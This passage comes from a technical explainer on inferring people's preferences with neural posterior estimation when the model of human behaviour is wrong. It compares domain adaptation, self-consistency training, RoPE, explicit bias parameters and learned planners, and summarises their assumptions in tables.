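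In the first row, rescaling nearly corrects the estimates, but the intervals stay too wide because the network does not account for strong responses being more informative. In the second, rescaling improves only the scale of the estimates and also amplifies the noise. The third population has the same wide spread of x as the first, but here it reflects real differences in preferences, which the adaptation removes. Domain adaptation therefore relies on the prior being right about real people.

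Domain adaptation can also fail when the data contain outliers. In the experiment by Bharti and colleagues, a domain-adaptation method's 95% regions contained the true parameters in only 15% of runs. The method needs the real data during training, so a new population may require retraining.

Self-consistency training uses unlabelled behaviour differently. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

log p(x) = log p(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(θ | x)

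The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. Training computes the right side for several values of θ, with the network's q(θ | x) in place of the exact posterior, and penalises any variation. This does not require knowing the person's objective, but the human model must have a formula for the likelihood.

The penalty can reduce approximation error on behaviour that simulated people rarely produce. It does not correct the human model, because it uses a formula from that model. Like slower sampling, it can therefore move an estimate further from the truth.

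### A few people with known objectives

RoPE (robust posterior estimation) also trains on a small set of real cases with known parameters. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, argue that this is less demanding than it seems, because anyone who needs to trust the results must eventually check them against such cases and could set a few aside for training.

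RoPE has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on simulated data.
2. For each real case with a known θ, run the simulator with the same θ. Adjust a copy of the summary network so that the real data get summaries similar to the simulated data's.
3. Match the remaining real cases to a new set of simulations by the similarity of their summaries.
4. Average the posteriors of the matched simulations, weighted by the strength of each match.

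The third step uses optimal transport, which pairs two whole collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains that a soft matching, which spreads each real case over several simulations, allows for errors left by the small calibration set. A softer matching gives a wider posterior, and if every simulation had equal weight, the average would be the prior.

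Because the simulations draw their parameters from the prior, the matching assumes that the parameters of real cases follow the same distribution. It would match a population with unusually strong preferences to simulated people with milder ones. A similar problem occurs in domain adaptation.

Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on four synthetic tasks and two real physical systems, and reported calibrated and informative intervals. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) found that its own method, which also uses known cases, was more accurate than RoPE on a simple task. RoPE was better calibrated on that task when few known cases were available, but its calibration did not improve significantly with more. In *MA-SBI*, a reimplementation of RoPE performed poorly with 12 real observations to match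 and somewhat better with 200. The original tests used hundreds, so a small study of people may have too few for the matching step.

Cases where a person's objective is known would have to come from a separate measurement, such as ratings, auction bids or assigned goals. Choices in a neutral setting, such as a booking site with no preselected seat, could also provide preferences that the bias does not affect.

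The measurement must use the same scale as θ. An analyst can't convert a rating of 8 out of 10 into choice probabilities without first deciding how many units of value it represents, and a mistake in that decision has the same effect as a wrong β.

Errors in measuring θ can also bias the estimate of s. In the example with one number, where s = 2, exact values of θ for 20 people would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.11. If the analyst instead used ratings with an error variance of 0.2, the estimate would approach 1.67 as the number of people grew. With many choices per person (a noise variance of 0.01), intervals based on this estimate would contain the true θ only 37% of the time. Repeated ratings would let the analyst correct the estimate of s. Testing the corrected network would then require other people, whose ratings were not used in the correction.

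### Giving biases their own parameters

An analyst who suspects a particular bias can add it to the simulated person and treat its strength as another unknown. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for people who discount the future inconsistently. Such a person may plan to walk past a tempting shop and then give in when they reach it. Someone with the same bias who expects to give in may take a detour.

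These patterns help an observer infer both the bias and the preference. A detour around a small reward would make little sense for someone who discounts consistently, so it is evidence of the bias. Neural posterior estimation can handle this without a new method. The analyst draws the bias from a prior along with θ, and the network learns a posterior that accounts for both.

The posterior usually becomes wider. In the example with one number, suppose the simulated person's s can be 0.5, 1 or 2, with equal probability. For someone with x = 1.5, the standard deviation of the posterior for θ rises from 0.45 to 0.53. More choices from this person hardly help. If they reduce the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 when s is known to be 1, but only to 0.50 when s is unknown, because the choices determine sθ almost exactly but not s and θ separately.

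In the traveller example, the analyst could add an unknown effect of preselection, b, to the value of the window seat. Let v be how much the traveller really prefers the window, and let v and b have independent standard normal priors. If the site preselects the window on every trip, the analyst can learn only that v + b = 0.5, even from unlimited choices. The 90% interval for v then runs from −0.91 to 1.41. It contains the true value of −0.5, unlike the narrow interval from the model without b, but it includes both positive and negative values, so the analyst still can't tell which seat the traveller prefers.

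Preselecting the window on only half of the trips would reveal both v = −0.5 and b = 1, which recovers the precision lost by adding the extra parameter. This works only if the analyst has thought of the bias and can assume that v is the same on both kinds of trip.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how people plan instead of listing possible biases. They modeled the person as a value iteration network, which takes a map and a reward function and computes actions through a series of adjustable planning steps. Training can fit the network to a person's actions by adjusting the planning steps, or by holding those steps fixed and adjusting the reward.

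Because behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed one further assumption, and tried two:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks.

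The tests used random grids and six kinds of simulated people. One kind planned optimally, one was short-sighted, two discounted future rewards inconsistently in different ways, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula. The score is the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the average score over the six kinds.

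| Model of the person | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann formula | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximate planning network loses more performance than learning the bias gains. For optimal people, the exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%, but this comparison favours the exact planner because its assumption that people are optimal was correct. For noisy people, it did much worse than either learned planner. Approximation error and misspecification both matter, and which is larger depends on the person.

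Another result shows why the additional assumption is necessary. When the researchers left out the near-optimal start and trained the planner and rewards together, the inferred rewards were almost useless, scoring about 3%. As with the choices between voting districts, the model predicted actions well despite inferring preferences poorly. This version was the best at predicting actions in new grids with the same rewards. For optimal people, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start.

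The experiments used thousands of demonstrations from simulated people and produced one reward function per task, so they do not show whether a learned planner would give calibrated intervals.

### Choosing between the remedies

The choice depends on what the analyst knows about the error and which data are available.

| Remedy | Main assumptions | Real data needed | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
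| Model of distorted summaries | Distortion does not depend on the objective | One person's behaviour | Biases that produce ordinary summaries |
| Contaminated simulations | Roughly known kind and frequency of lapses | None for training | Lasting biases and unexpected kinds of lapse |
| Corrected summaries or down-weighted outliers | Few outliers; continuous data for down-weighting | Many observations per person | Biases that look like a different objective |
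| Domain adaptation | Correct prior | Behaviour from many people | Wrong interval widths; reversed preferences |
| Self-consistency training | Correct human model with a likelihood formula | Unlabelled behaviour | All misspecification |
| RoPE | Correct prior; accurate known cases | A few people with measured objectives and many without | Errors in the measured objectives |
| Bias parameters | The real bias is among those listed | Behaviour in varied situations | Unlisted biases |
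| Learned planner | Same planning across tasks, plus known rewards or near-optimal behaviour | Many demonstrations | Biases that change between tasks; approximation error |
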